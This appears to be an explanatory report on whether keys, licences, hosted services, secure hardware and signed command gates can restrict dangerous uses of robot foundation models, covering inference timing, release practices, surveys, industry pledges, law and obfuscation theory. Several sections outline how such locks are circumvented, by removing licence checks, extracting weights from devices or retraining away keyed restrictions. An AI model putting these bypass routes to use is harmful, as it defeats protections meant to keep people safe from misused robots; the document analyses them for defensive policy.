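# Can Keys and Licences Restrict Dangerous Uses of Robot Foundation Models?

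## What is being locked, and where a key can act

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and that developers can adapt to many tasks and robot bodies. It is one kind of robot policy, a function that determines a robot's actions from what it senses and what people tell it to do. For decades a policy did one job. Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* gives stitching wounds and climbing stairs as examples. A foundation model does many jobs with one set of weights, the numbers the network has learned. Anyone who has the weights in usable form can run, copy and alter the model.

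Gating a model means making it, or one of its capabilities, available only to someone who presents a cryptographic key, a licence or some other authorisation. Software companies have long gated ordinary programs. It is much less clear whether gating can prevent dangerous uses of robot models, partly because there are few studies on robots.

Suppose a maker ships a kitchen arm that can stir, wash up and cut, and wants the cutting skill to work only in licensed kitchens. This case is plausible. Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that builds some of the best-known robot models, lists CloudChef and Chef Robotics among its partners and early users in its announcement *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

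### How a robot policy runs

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026), a survey of the field, divides a VLA into three parts. A visual encoder turns camera images into numerical features, a language backbone combines those features with the written instruction, and an action decoder produces commands for the robot. The policy, written π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l), assigns a probability to each possible action a_t, given the weights θ, the observations o_≤t up to time t and the instruction l.

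*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model in detail. The model has about 3.3 billion parameters, or weights. It takes in two or three camera images, a command in words and the current angles of the robot's joints, and it returns an action chunk, which is a sequence of 50 future actions. It produces the chunk by flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and refines it, here in ten steps. The larger part of the network processes the images and the command once. A smaller part of 300 million parameters, the action expert, then runs once per step. Each time, the network computes a direction v from the current chunk A and the inputs o, and the chunk moves a tenth of the way along v: A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o).

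A controller then works through the chunk. Robots that ran at 50 actions a second executed 25 actions, half a second of movement, before the model computed a new chunk. Slower arms executed 16 actions over 0.8 seconds. The model did not run again while the robot followed these actions. Below this level, a faster servo loop keeps each motor on its target. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) puts a common industrial servo loop at about 1,000 cycles a second, and stresses that model output becomes motion only after the controller has fitted it to the robot's limits.

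The model's inputs contain no field for a licence, an address or the user's identity, so unless the maker adds something, the network processes "slice the onion" the same way in a licensed kitchen and an unlicensed one. The outputs are chunks of numbers for joints and grippers, and no label marks a chunk as cutting. The maker also can't simply remove the weights that produce cutting, because the same weights produce stirring. Newer models have kept this form. *π*0.6* (2025) describes chunks of joint angles and gripper commands at 50 actions a second. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a similar design for its successor, π0.7, with a four-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter action expert.

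### The kitchen arm's 27 milliseconds

A lock takes time to run, and the time available depends on how fast the model runs. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, timed π0 on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. One inference, meaning one full pass from images to action chunk, took 20.0 ms with one camera view, 27.3 ms with two and 36.8 ms with three. The conditions were favourable, since the instruction was empty and the timings exclude image resizing, which the team put at under 0.06 ms when done well. Physical Intelligence's own published code took 53.7 ms with two views. The speedup came mainly from removing overhead and rearranging the calculation, and the team estimated that no implementation on that card could get much below 20.6 ms.

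The π0 paper also gives a figure of 27 ms, which is easy to confuse with this one but covers only the ten refinement steps. Encoding the images took another 14 ms and the pass over the observations took 32 ms, for a total of 73 ms with three cameras, or 86 ms when the robot reached the computer over Wi-Fi.

If the kitchen arm has two cameras and needs a new chunk every half second, inference at the faster figure fills about 5% of the cycle. A lock could make each inference about eighteen times slower before it took longer than the movement it had to cover. Slow work can tolerate long delays. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), the model computed the next chunk while the robot was still executing the last one, and the robot could light a match with delays above 300 ms.

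Tasks that need fast reactions leave far less time for a lock to run. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second allows 33 ms per frame, so an arm that must respond to every frame has about 6 ms to spare. Ma and colleagues tested this case with a gripper that had to close on a falling pen, and it caught the pen in all ten trials. Stopping an arm when a hand comes near the blade is arguably more like catching the pen than folding laundry, so a slow lock could itself become a hazard there.

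The 27 ms figure is for one model on one card. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 7.42 ms for a smaller model on the same type of card, while *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) measured 261.9 ms from request to returned chunk on an older RTX 3090. A lock might add a tolerable delay to one of these models but be unusable on another.

### Which models outsiders can hold

Physical Intelligence (2025) released the code and weights of π0 in February 2025. Its stated aim was to let anyone fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples. In the company's own experiments, 1 to 20 hours of robot data were enough to fine-tune it for a variety of tasks. The weights of its successor, π0.5, can also be downloaded, although according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, Physical Intelligence held back some components, including the one that predicts subtasks.

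The company has instead offered its latest models through a hosted service since October 2026, in beta with a waitlist. Customers upload their data, the company fine-tunes a model on machines it manages, and the customer's robot sends observations over the network and receives actions back. Most of the applications shown in the announcement ran this way, and some had trouble with network connections.

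NVIDIA has gone further towards open distribution. Jayaraj reported in June 2026 that developers were getting the company's GR00T models through channels such as Hugging Face's LeRobot, and that NVIDIA expected to release a new version, N2, later in the year. He also lists OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Such models can run outside a laboratory. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes software that runs π0 and GR00T N1.7 on an RTX 3060, a modest consumer graphics card. With this software, π0 succeeded in 175 of 200 trials on that card and in 171 of 200 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer built for robots.

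Google DeepMind controls access to its robot models more tightly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the Gemini Robotics 2 generation in July 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reported that developers had to join a waitlist for the model that produces movements, while a separate planning model, ER 2, was open to users of Google AI Studio. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reported over 100 selected testers and described a lighter version, On-Device 2, that runs on the robot without a network connection.

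*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on 10 November 2026 and presented it as the company's most capable model of this kind. The model runs on cloud servers and is not available to the public, but partners including Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics already have it, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica.

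The newest models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind are accessible only through servers, while anyone can download slightly older ones. How much this improves safety depends on how far the downloadable models fall short, and nobody seems to have measured that on tasks such as cutting. People could also avoid robot models altogether by using a general-purpose model. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites a test in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated arm without task-specific training. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average over 42 tasks, against 6.91% for π0.5. Both rates are low, but a licensing scheme that covered only models sold for robots would not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

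Hardware may push future models onto servers or onto the robot itself. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) found that a version of π0 scaled up to 16.7 billion parameters did not fit in the memory of an RTX 4090 and reached only 2.1 inferences a second on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor robot computer, whereas a data-centre chip sustained 9.6 a second for a model of 81 billion. This favours running large models on servers. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new non-profit, expects strong pressure to run models on board, because doing so avoids delays and dropped connections. It warns that on-board models will be harder to secure against malicious use.

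### Five places for a key

The key can act inside the network. With a model lock, the maker changes the weights or the training so that the network works properly only with the right key, which might accompany the input or undo a secret rearrangement of the weights. An unlicensed kitchen would have the complete file, but its arm would cut badly or not at all. In principle, the lock can restrict one skill without affecting the rest, which suits this example. The lock's effectiveness then depends on how hard it is to restore the missing skill without the key.

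A simpler choice is to encrypt the weight file. The arm's software decrypts it at start-up if the kitchen has the key, and a thief who takes only the storage drive gets nothing useful. The maker could also supply cutting as a separate set of fine-tuned weights and encrypt only those. An encrypted file often comes with a licence check, in which ordinary software outside the neural network tests whether the user is entitled to run the model. But the processor needs the decrypted weights to do its 27 ms of arithmetic, so someone who controls the machine may be able to copy the model while it runs.

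Moving the key into the processor addresses that weakness. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a chip meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip decrypts the weights only inside this area. Before handing over the key, the maker can demand remote attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software the device is running. The kitchen arm's model runs on a graphics card, so the protection has to extend to that card, and it has to withstand physical attack by an owner with tools and time.

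With a remote server, the weights never reach the kitchen. The arm sends its images and instruction, and the server checks the account and sends back a chunk of actions. The maker can refuse cutting requests from unlicensed accounts, keep records, and withdraw access later (revocation). If the server stopped answering mid-job, an arm like π0's would hold at most 50 more actions, or one second of movement at full rate. The arm therefore depends on the network. The π0 team measured 13 ms of added delay over Wi-Fi, which is small compared with half a second but large compared with 6 ms.

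The last place a key can act is between the policy and the motors. A command gate there lets only authorised commands through, typically ones that carry a valid digital signature. The gate works the same way whichever network produced a command, so it could block an unlicensed model that the owner had downloaded and installed, which is not possible at any of the other four places. It cannot restrict a different arm that has no gate. It also receives only joint angles, and a signature on those proves where they came from but not what the movement will do. To restrict cutting in particular, the gate would need another signal, such as a sensor that reports which tool the arm is holding. The gate could check two chunks, fifty actions or a thousand servo cycles a second, with less time per check at the higher rates.

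### Three attackers

How well any of these locks holds depends on what access the attacker has. An attacker with query access can only send requests to the model, as a cook could after borrowing a licensed kitchen's password. An attacker with device access owns a robot with the model sealed inside. A restaurant that bought a robot arm second-hand, for example, can open the case, cut the network cable and try again as often as it likes. An attacker with weight access has the weights in usable form, whether downloaded, stolen or extracted from a device.

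Physical Intelligence's hosted service and Gemini Robotics 2.5 give their users query access. A model like On-Device 2 gives device access to anyone who obtains the robot. π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA give the public weight access, and their developers cannot recall the copies. An attacker can also gain a higher level of access than they were given. For example, a restaurant that extracted the weights from its robot arm would then have weight access, as would anyone it sent the file to.

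Ordinary engineering shows what people can do with access to a model's weights. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news aggregator, relays Multiverse Computing's claim that it shrank π0.5 by 60%, enough to run on a robot computer with 8 GB of memory, and improved its scores on three public benchmarks. According to Jayaraj, Physical Intelligence lists its code as needing 22.5 GB of memory for a light form of fine-tuning and 70 GB for full fine-tuning, so the light form fits on a single high-end consumer graphics card. None of this is misuse, but a person who wanted an unlicensed cutting arm could try to teach cutting to an open model instead of breaking the maker's lock. A few hours of demonstrations could be enough if cutting is as easy to add as the skills Physical Intelligence tried.

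### Three aims

Work on locked models often conflates three aims that need different locks. One aim is to protect property, as when the maker of the kitchen arm wants to prevent a rival from running its model without paying. A lock serves this purpose if breaking it costs more than a licence. It doesn't have to stop everyone, because a few pirates won't ruin the business. A watermark, a hidden signal that identifies a model or its owner, can help to prove theft, though it doesn't prevent anyone from using the model.

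Protecting privacy means locking the data rather than the model. The arm's cameras film the staff, and the kitchen may want to keep those images from the maker. The customer should therefore hold the key, which may have to keep out the company that runs the server. Privacy can conflict with preventing misuse, because a maker that cannot read the images is less likely to notice someone using the arm to threaten people.

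Preventing harm is the most demanding of the three. A single attacker may be enough to cause it, and if that attacker publishes the unlocked weights, the lock no longer restricts anyone. A key also controls only who may use the arm. A licensed user can still request something dangerous, so the maker also needs some check on the request itself. Google DeepMind released a set of 1,500 prompts for testing whether people can talk a robot into a dangerous action. According to UA.News, the company says a system using its Gemini 4 Argon model stayed safe in 98.8% of attempts. The test measures refusals, so a high score doesn't show how well a key would keep attackers out.

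The same experimental result can count as success at protecting the maker's property and failure at preventing harm. If an arm without the key cuts with half its normal accuracy, hardly anyone would want the product, so the maker's property is fairly safe. But an inaccurate blade may be more dangerous to people nearby than an accurate one. A lock meant to prevent harm has to leave the arm still, or at least harmless, when the key is missing, and a low task score alone does not establish that.

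## What researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed

Researchers, robot makers and legislators have all asked for limits on what people may do with general-purpose robots. Most of the proposals and laws below don't specify what key would enforce those limits, where it would act or which attackers it would have to withstand.

### Options between open and closed release

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) is one of the few proposals specific to robotics. Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, a programme director at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, start from cases in which people have already put open software to military use. Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones on Betaflight, a free flight-control program, and the Islamic State flew commercial drones using open-source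 software. They note that military use isn't necessarily misuse, but they worry that developers who publish their work lose control over where it ends up.

Righetti and Boulanin expect robot foundation models to make misuse easier. As open models come to work across more robot bodies and sensors, a person needs less engineering to adapt one for harm. They think any motivated individual or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts, whereas only a few well-resourced actors can still obtain nuclear or biological weapons.

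They propose treating openness as a continuum and list eight measures short of keeping a system closed. Developers can leave problematic details out of a publication, add statistical noise to protect sensitive data, or release a system in stages while watching for misuse. Developers can also limit access to trusted people who accept terms of use, or publish a version with reduced capabilities. They can add technical safeguards, including geofencing (which restricts a machine by location), monitoring and anti-tamper mechanisms. The last two measures are licence terms that forbid certain uses and lobbying for regulation.

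Only some of these measures involve a lock. A kitchen arm sold without cutting skills has nothing to unlock, so an attacker has to train the skill in, perhaps with only a few hours of demonstrations. Controlled access needs a way to tell trusted people from others. Geofencing and anti-tamper mechanisms have to keep working on a machine that the attacker may own. Righetti and Boulanin give each measure a sentence or two. They do not test any of them on a robot model or estimate what an attacker would have to spend. For anti-tamper mechanisms, they point to weapon systems, where the buyer is usually a government with its own reasons to keep the protection intact.

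They suggest basing the level of protection for a piece of work on a risk score, calculated by rating the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two. Suppose the maker of the kitchen arm rates misuse of the cutting skill as moderately likely (2) and very harmful (3), giving a score of 6. In their example, 6 falls into both the medium-risk band, which calls for some reduction measures, and the high-risk band, which calls for drastic action or avoiding the risk altogether. A maker scoring its own product would have a reason to choose the lower band. The authors accept that the ratings are partly subjective and want people with different interests to take part in them.

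### The comparison with gene synthesis

In the proposal closest to a key, Righetti and Boulanin suggest that online repositories should require people who want certain high-risk code or data to prove their identity through a trusted source and state what they intend to do with it. Companies that make DNA to order already commonly ask their customers for this. Professional bodies such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society could sort robotics work into risk levels, with no checks at the lowest level, partial checks at the next and stricter ones above that. Work judged unacceptable would be excluded from mainstream venues.

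The comparison with gene synthesis is useful, but it makes screening the users of robot models look more effective than it is. A gene-synthesis company keeps its machines, decides on each order separately and can compare the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones. A repository decides once whether to give a user the weights, and has no further part in how they are used. It also can't check a stated purpose such as "commercial kitchen" against the file, because the same weights serve every purpose. Once an approved user passes the file on, later users can get it without being checked.

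A gated download would still stop some merely curious people and record who asked for access. A hosted model more closely resembles gene synthesis because in both cases the company keeps the machine and sees each request. Righetti and Boulanin don't propose moving everything to such services. They write that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response", and they want clear rules to stop laboratories, companies and governments from using risk checks as an excuse for secrecy.

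### One study in 96

Researchers have done very little work on keys for robot models. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on the security and privacy of robots that run on foundation models. They gathered 290 candidate papers by searching scholarly databases and the main security and robotics conferences, and by following citations in both directions. After screening, they kept 96 papers in the final set, last updated in June 2026.

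The team lists only one study under key-based gating and classifies it under privacy. In that study, a policy adapts to one person's habits but shows them only when it receives that person's key, and otherwise falls back to its general behaviour. This may suit a user who wants to hide personal preferences, but it doesn't prevent misuse if the general behaviour is itself dangerous.

The survey's table of work on the model itself lists ten defences, none of which restricts dangerous uses to authorised people. Seven defend against security threats. Six of these harden the model through its training, its structure or the merging of weights, and the seventh monitors the model for unsafe internal states while it runs. The three privacy defences are the keyed policy and two methods that keep training data on users' own machines.

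This count depends on how the team searched. The survey's example search terms include "jailbreak", "backdoor" and "runtime guardrail" but no word for a licence, a key or a watermark, so the search could have missed work presented as intellectual property protection. Gong and colleagues also describe their selection as representative and don't claim it is complete. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results, but it isn't independent because it used the first survey as a starting point. It collected 61 records of defences up to 15 August 2026 and discusses them under seven headings, none of which concerns keys or licences. The defences it found were concentrated on checking actions and monitoring robots at run time.

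### Records as well as restrictions

In their survey, Gong and colleagues list eight governance measures: certification, auditing, documentation, access control, deployment restrictions, incident reporting, privacy rules and the allocation of liability. A key could enforce only access control and deployment restrictions. Gong and colleagues do not say who would issue the authorisation or what should happen when somebody withdraws it.

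The team also notes that a robot may involve a model developer, a manufacturer, a cloud company and the business that runs it, and that each can blame another after an accident. To work out who is responsible, investigators need to know where the model came from, which updates it received and what it did at the time. These records may be incomplete or inaccessible, or may contain private information. If the kitchen arm injures a cook, for instance, the inspector would want to know which weights were running and who had unlocked the cutting skill. Camera recordings could help, but they also show the staff at work.

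Gong and colleagues suggest combining three techniques, though they regard the combination as an unsolved problem. A cryptographic commitment makes any later change to a record detectable. Attestation by secure hardware helps show that the robot's reports have not been tampered with. A zero-knowledge proof lets the record's holder prove one fact from it without revealing the rest. The resulting log would not prevent misuse, as a lock is meant to, but it would let an investigator establish afterwards who unlocked a robot arm.

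The survey also divides a robot's life into six stages. The last covers retirement and the disposal of model weights, which matters for the restaurant that buys its robot arm second-hand. None of the studies in the team's table of model-level work belongs to this last stage.

### What the robot makers promised

Manufacturers took up the subject after people armed robots themselves and published videos of them. In October 2022, Fortune reported that Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree had promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. According to The Robot Report, some of the videos showed robots made by some of these companies.

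In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, available in full on ANYbotics' website, ANYbotics and the other signatory companies pledged not to weaponise their own mobile robots or the software they develop for them, and not to support others in doing so. They promised to review customers' intended applications "when possible" and to explore technological features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

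The companies have therefore promised only to explore technical features. They named no specific feature, set no date and did not invite anyone to check their progress. Reviewing customers resembles the gene-synthesis check and has a similar weakness, since a company may know who first buys a robot but not who buys it next. The pledge also leaves out some kinds of misuse because it concerns weapons on mobile robots. It does not cover a fixed robot arm holding a knife, for example. Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, which develop the models described in the previous section, are not among the six signatories.

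The companies said their commitment would not be enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, made the same request in a statement that The Robot Report reprinted. Righetti and Boulanin welcome the letter as an attempt at self-regulation but consider it very narrow. They would like roboticists to identify more uses that should be off limits or need extra care.

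### Licences as legal terms

Developers can set out such limits in an acceptable-use licence, a legal text that permits the use of software on condition that the user avoids certain purposes. It differs from a licence check, which is a piece of software. Righetti and Boulanin want researchers as well as companies to adopt such terms. If a user broke them, the developer would have grounds to revoke access, refuse updates, sue or blacklist the user. The terms could apply in every country, though Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-imposed rules may not be a strong enough legal basis to hold violators to account.

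How much these remedies achieve depends on how the violator gets access to the model. The operator of a hosted model can close an account the same day. A maker whose model is sealed inside the arm can withhold updates, but the installed version may keep working. Once somebody has the weights, the developer can only sue, and has to find the person first. Righetti and Boulanin mention reports that the Chinese military was using Llama, Meta's family of language models with published weights. Meta's terms prohibited military use when those reports appeared in November 2024, but the prohibition had no effect on copies already downloaded.

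Many open licences do not restrict how a model is used. Physical Intelligence published its π0 code under Apache 2.0, a common licence that allows use for any purpose and grants an irrevocable copyright permission. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, the usual reference, excludes licences that forbid a field of use. A developer can still publish weights under a licence that bans use in weapons, but many programmers will not accept the model as open source.

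A licence can also penalise users for breaking a technical lock. Under the 2025 text of NVIDIA's Open Model License, which the company has attached to many downloadable models, users automatically lose their rights if they bypass a safety guardrail, encryption or an authentication mechanism in the model without substituting a similar guardrail. This may well deter a company with lawyers and assets, but an attacker who already intends to hurt someone has little reason to care about breaching a licence.

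### Bills against armed robots

Massachusetts has come closest to the prohibition the manufacturers asked for. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, describes bill H.5444, which would ban the manufacture, sale and use of robots equipped with weapons. The bill would also ban using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Violators would face criminal penalties, and people they harmed could sue. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and in June 2026 it was before a Senate committee. The formal session was due to end on 31 July.

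The ban exempts federal defence work, the state's National Guard and defence contractors. Police could use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat, but they would need warrants where the constitution requires them and would have to file regular reports. The attorney general could grant waivers for research and education.

The bill's prohibitions on threats and restraint would apply to the kitchen arm whether or not a knife counts as a weapon. But as Mintz describes it, the bill governs what people do and would not require the maker to build in a lock. Under the Senate version, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies*, companies could obtain a waiver to test anti-weaponisation technologies, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's official summary. The waiver would remove one obstacle to developing locks, because an engineer who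 mounted a weapon on a robot to test whether a lock would stop it from operating might otherwise be breaking the law.

Boston Dynamics, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and two industry associations back the bill. Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill, AB 2681. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because, according to Mintz, he thought it would restrict useful police work too much.

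Police use remains disputed. Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many US lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protected them from police use of armed drones and robots. This is a problem for any key scheme, because somebody has to decide who is authorised. Even a perfect lock would let police with a valid key use an armed robot, which critics like Guariglia would want the law to forbid.

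International law has no list of forbidden robot uses that a lock could enforce. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and agreed on some general principles in 2019, but Righetti and Boulanin report that governments remain widely divided over what to prohibit. A UN conference considered the subject again in November 2026.

### European rules on tampering

The EU's Machinery Regulation comes closer to requiring a lock. It was adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027, and covers industrial robots among other machines. Makers must protect against accidental or intentional corruption of software and data that are critical to a machine's compliance with safety requirements. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable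 attacks by third parties that would lead to a hazard.

For the kitchen arm, this rule would cover the software that stops the blade when a hand comes near. The maker could comply with signed software, a protected controller and a log of changes. The regulation does not require the maker to restrict the cutting skill to licensed kitchens, but the maker might still do so if its risk assessment showed that people could not use the arm to cut safely without training.

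The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation of 2024 whose main duties begin on 11 December 2027, applies to most products with digital components. Makers must prevent unauthorised access by suitable means such as authentication, and must protect commands, programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised. They must therefore guard against an outsider who takes control of a robot arm over the internet. An owner who installs a different model has authorised the change, so the act does not require makers to prevent it, though it permits them to do so.

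The act does not cover free software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned cutting model at no charge might have no duties under it, while a company that sells an arm with the same model would have to secure the arm.

### American law on breaking locks

US copyright law protects locks that makers choose to install. Section 1201, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids trade in tools designed for that purpose. An encrypted program on the kitchen arm plausibly counts as such a work. It is less clear whether the weights do, because copyright protects human authorship and lawyers disagree about whether it extends to numbers produced by automated training.

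A command gate fits the law less well because it controls access to motors, not to a copyrighted work. US courts have also disagreed about whether breaking a lock must be connected to copyright infringement to count as illegal circumvention. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit required that connection in a 2004 case about garage-door openers, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in 2010. A restaurant that unlocks a skill on a robot arm it owns may not infringe anyone's copyright, so its liability could depend on which court hears the case.

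Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions. The October 2024 exemptions allow people, under certain conditions, to break digital locks for good-faith security research and to repair vehicles, consumer devices and, for the first time, commercial equipment for preparing food in shops and restaurants. That last category might include the kitchen arm. The repair exemption covers only diagnosis, maintenance and repair, so it would not excuse a restaurant that unlocked the arm's cutting function to avoid the fee.

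The two acts are hard to separate. A technician who gets past the lock to replace a failed motor may leave the arm open to other changes. The exemptions don't allow people to trade in unlocking tools, which limits how far a legitimate repair method can spread and what researchers can share when they find a weakness. Section 1201 permits locks and punishes some people who break them, but it can also hinder the outside testing that would show whether a lock works.

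In the same round, the Librarian declined to exempt research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI systems. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came largely from the platforms' terms and account rules, not from section 1201. Researchers who want to test a hosted robot model could face the same problem, because the company can close their accounts without relying on copyright law.

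### Export rules and foreign robots

Export law could require developers to control who receives the weights of robot models. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Today's downloadable robot models would not have come close to the threshold. OpenVLA builds on a language model with seven billion parameters, trained on about two trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so that language model took 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. A rule based on the amount of computation does not measure the physical skills that make a robot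 model dangerous.

The general US export rules largely exclude technology and software that a developer has published for anyone to obtain. A company that posts its weights openly can thus face fewer export obligations than one that shares them only with selected foreign partners, although the second company is being more careful. This discourages gating, at least for developers who are otherwise indifferent between gating and open release. Righetti and Boulanin warn roboticists to expect questions about whether export controls apply to their work.

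Other US bills would restrict robots by country of origin. The American Security Robotics Act, which two senators planned to introduce in March, would stop the federal government from buying or operating unmanned ground vehicles made by adversaries such as China (Reuters, *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots*, 2026). In July the House passed a bill that would ban the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). Neither source mentions a lock as a way to comply.

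The senators' reasons are still relevant to locks. They feared that Chinese robots could send data to China or take commands from there. Their bill would let the military and law enforcement agencies study such robots only if the robots could not exchange data with China. Unitree, which signed the 2022 letter, is among the companies that US lawmakers distrust. Yet a manufacturer needs some channel to a robot to withdraw a dangerous user's authorisation. If a foreign company can disable a stolen robot arm, it can also disable one that is working in a government kitchen.

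### The case for open release

One argument for publishing robot models is that it lets more people do research. Righetti and Boulanin say that open papers, software and hardware lower the cost of entry, let others reproduce results, and speed up the development of reliable systems. Much of what is known about running these models comes from people outside the companies that built them. Because Physical Intelligence released π0, one team was able to make it run faster, and other developers got it to run on a modest graphics card.

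Safety research also benefits from access to model weights. Gong and colleagues note that defences inside the model often require access to its weights or training process, while real systems increasingly rely on closed services. A university group that can only send requests to a hosted model cannot retrain it to resist attacks or look inside it for signs of an unsafe action. The group can report failures to the company, but the company may not respond.

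Open code can still be insecure, because openness lets other people look for faults but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Righetti and Boulanin cite an attempt by unknown attackers to plant a secret entry point in XZ Utils, a compression program distributed with Linux. They also cite a finding that most users of ROS, the most widely used open robot software, admit to investing too little in security.

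Controlled access, in which developers give the weights only to vetted researchers, could preserve part of the benefit. This would probably work well for an established laboratory, but a student without an institution, or a group in a country that the developer's government distrusts, could find it much harder to get approval. Each approved copy could also leak, and developers would be choosing who may examine their products.

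The disagreement depends largely on how much an open robot model adds to what a malicious person can already do with a hobby drone and free flight software. If it adds little, gating mainly burdens honest users, but the case for gating is stronger if the model makes up for skills the person lacks. Righetti and Boulanin have no figure for this, and they propose that a professional body keep a systematic record of real misuse that covers which technology people used, where and for what.

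## What theory says about keys when the user holds the weights

An attacker with weight access runs the model on a computer they control, so they can read its memory, edit its software and train the network further. This suggests that no key can restrict the model for long. An encrypted weight file is safe only until the machine decrypts it to run the model. The attacker can remove a licence check that runs on their own machine. If the maker trained the network to work properly only with a key, the attacker can train it again to work without one.

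Each of these claims depends on an assumption, and cryptographers have found ways to defeat some of them, at least in theory. Their results are mostly about hiding a computation and rarely address how to stop someone from relearning it.

### The assumptions behind the argument

Christie, Parekh and Losey built a keyed robot policy in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*. They note that existing encryption methods protect weights only until the model runs. Their point assumes that the robot arm's owner can then read the decrypted weights in memory. Engineers design secure processors to prevent this, and cryptographers can calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

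*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest licence check as a locked model that takes an input x and a permission p. If p is a valid signature for x, it returns M(x), the output of the original model M, and otherwise it returns nothing. Someone who can read the program can delete this check and be left with M. A stronger signature scheme doesn't help, because the attacker never has to forge a signature. The attack works only if the attacker can tell the check apart from the model. A maker could use program obfuscation to blend the two so thoroughly that nobody could separate them.

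Retraining needs suitable examples, and it is worthwhile only if restoring a skill takes much less work than the maker put into creating it. Researchers have tested whether it does with experiments on locked language and vision models. A maker could defeat retraining with a network that resists all further training, but customers download models such as π0 to fine-tune them. Nobody seems to have proved that an ordinary neural network can be both useful to its holder and hard to retrain.

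### Obfuscating the model

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of the code. Ideally the result would be a "virtual black box", meaning that people couldn't efficiently learn anything from the code that they couldn't also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. If a locked robot model were obfuscated this way, an attacker who had the weights would be no better off than one who could only query the model.

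Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed a family of programs whose original code anyone can recover from any working version, however scrambled. The recovery takes time roughly proportional to the square of the program's running time. Yet someone who can only send queries to such a program can do no better than guess at one particular bit of its code.

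The basic construction uses two programs. A "safe" contains a secret password and a secret reply, and gives the reply only to someone who enters the password. A "tester" takes another program as input and checks whether it gives the right reply to the password. Anyone who has the safe's code, even in scrambled form, can run the tester on it and get a yes. Someone who can only query the programs has no code to give the tester and would have to guess the password.

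The result also holds for obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately. Under widely believed assumptions, it extends to constant-depth threshold circuits, which are close relatives of shallow neural networks, so simplicity alone doesn't exempt a neural network. But Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and a kitchen arm doesn't need a program of that kind. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program and leaves open whether some obfuscator could work for robot policies.

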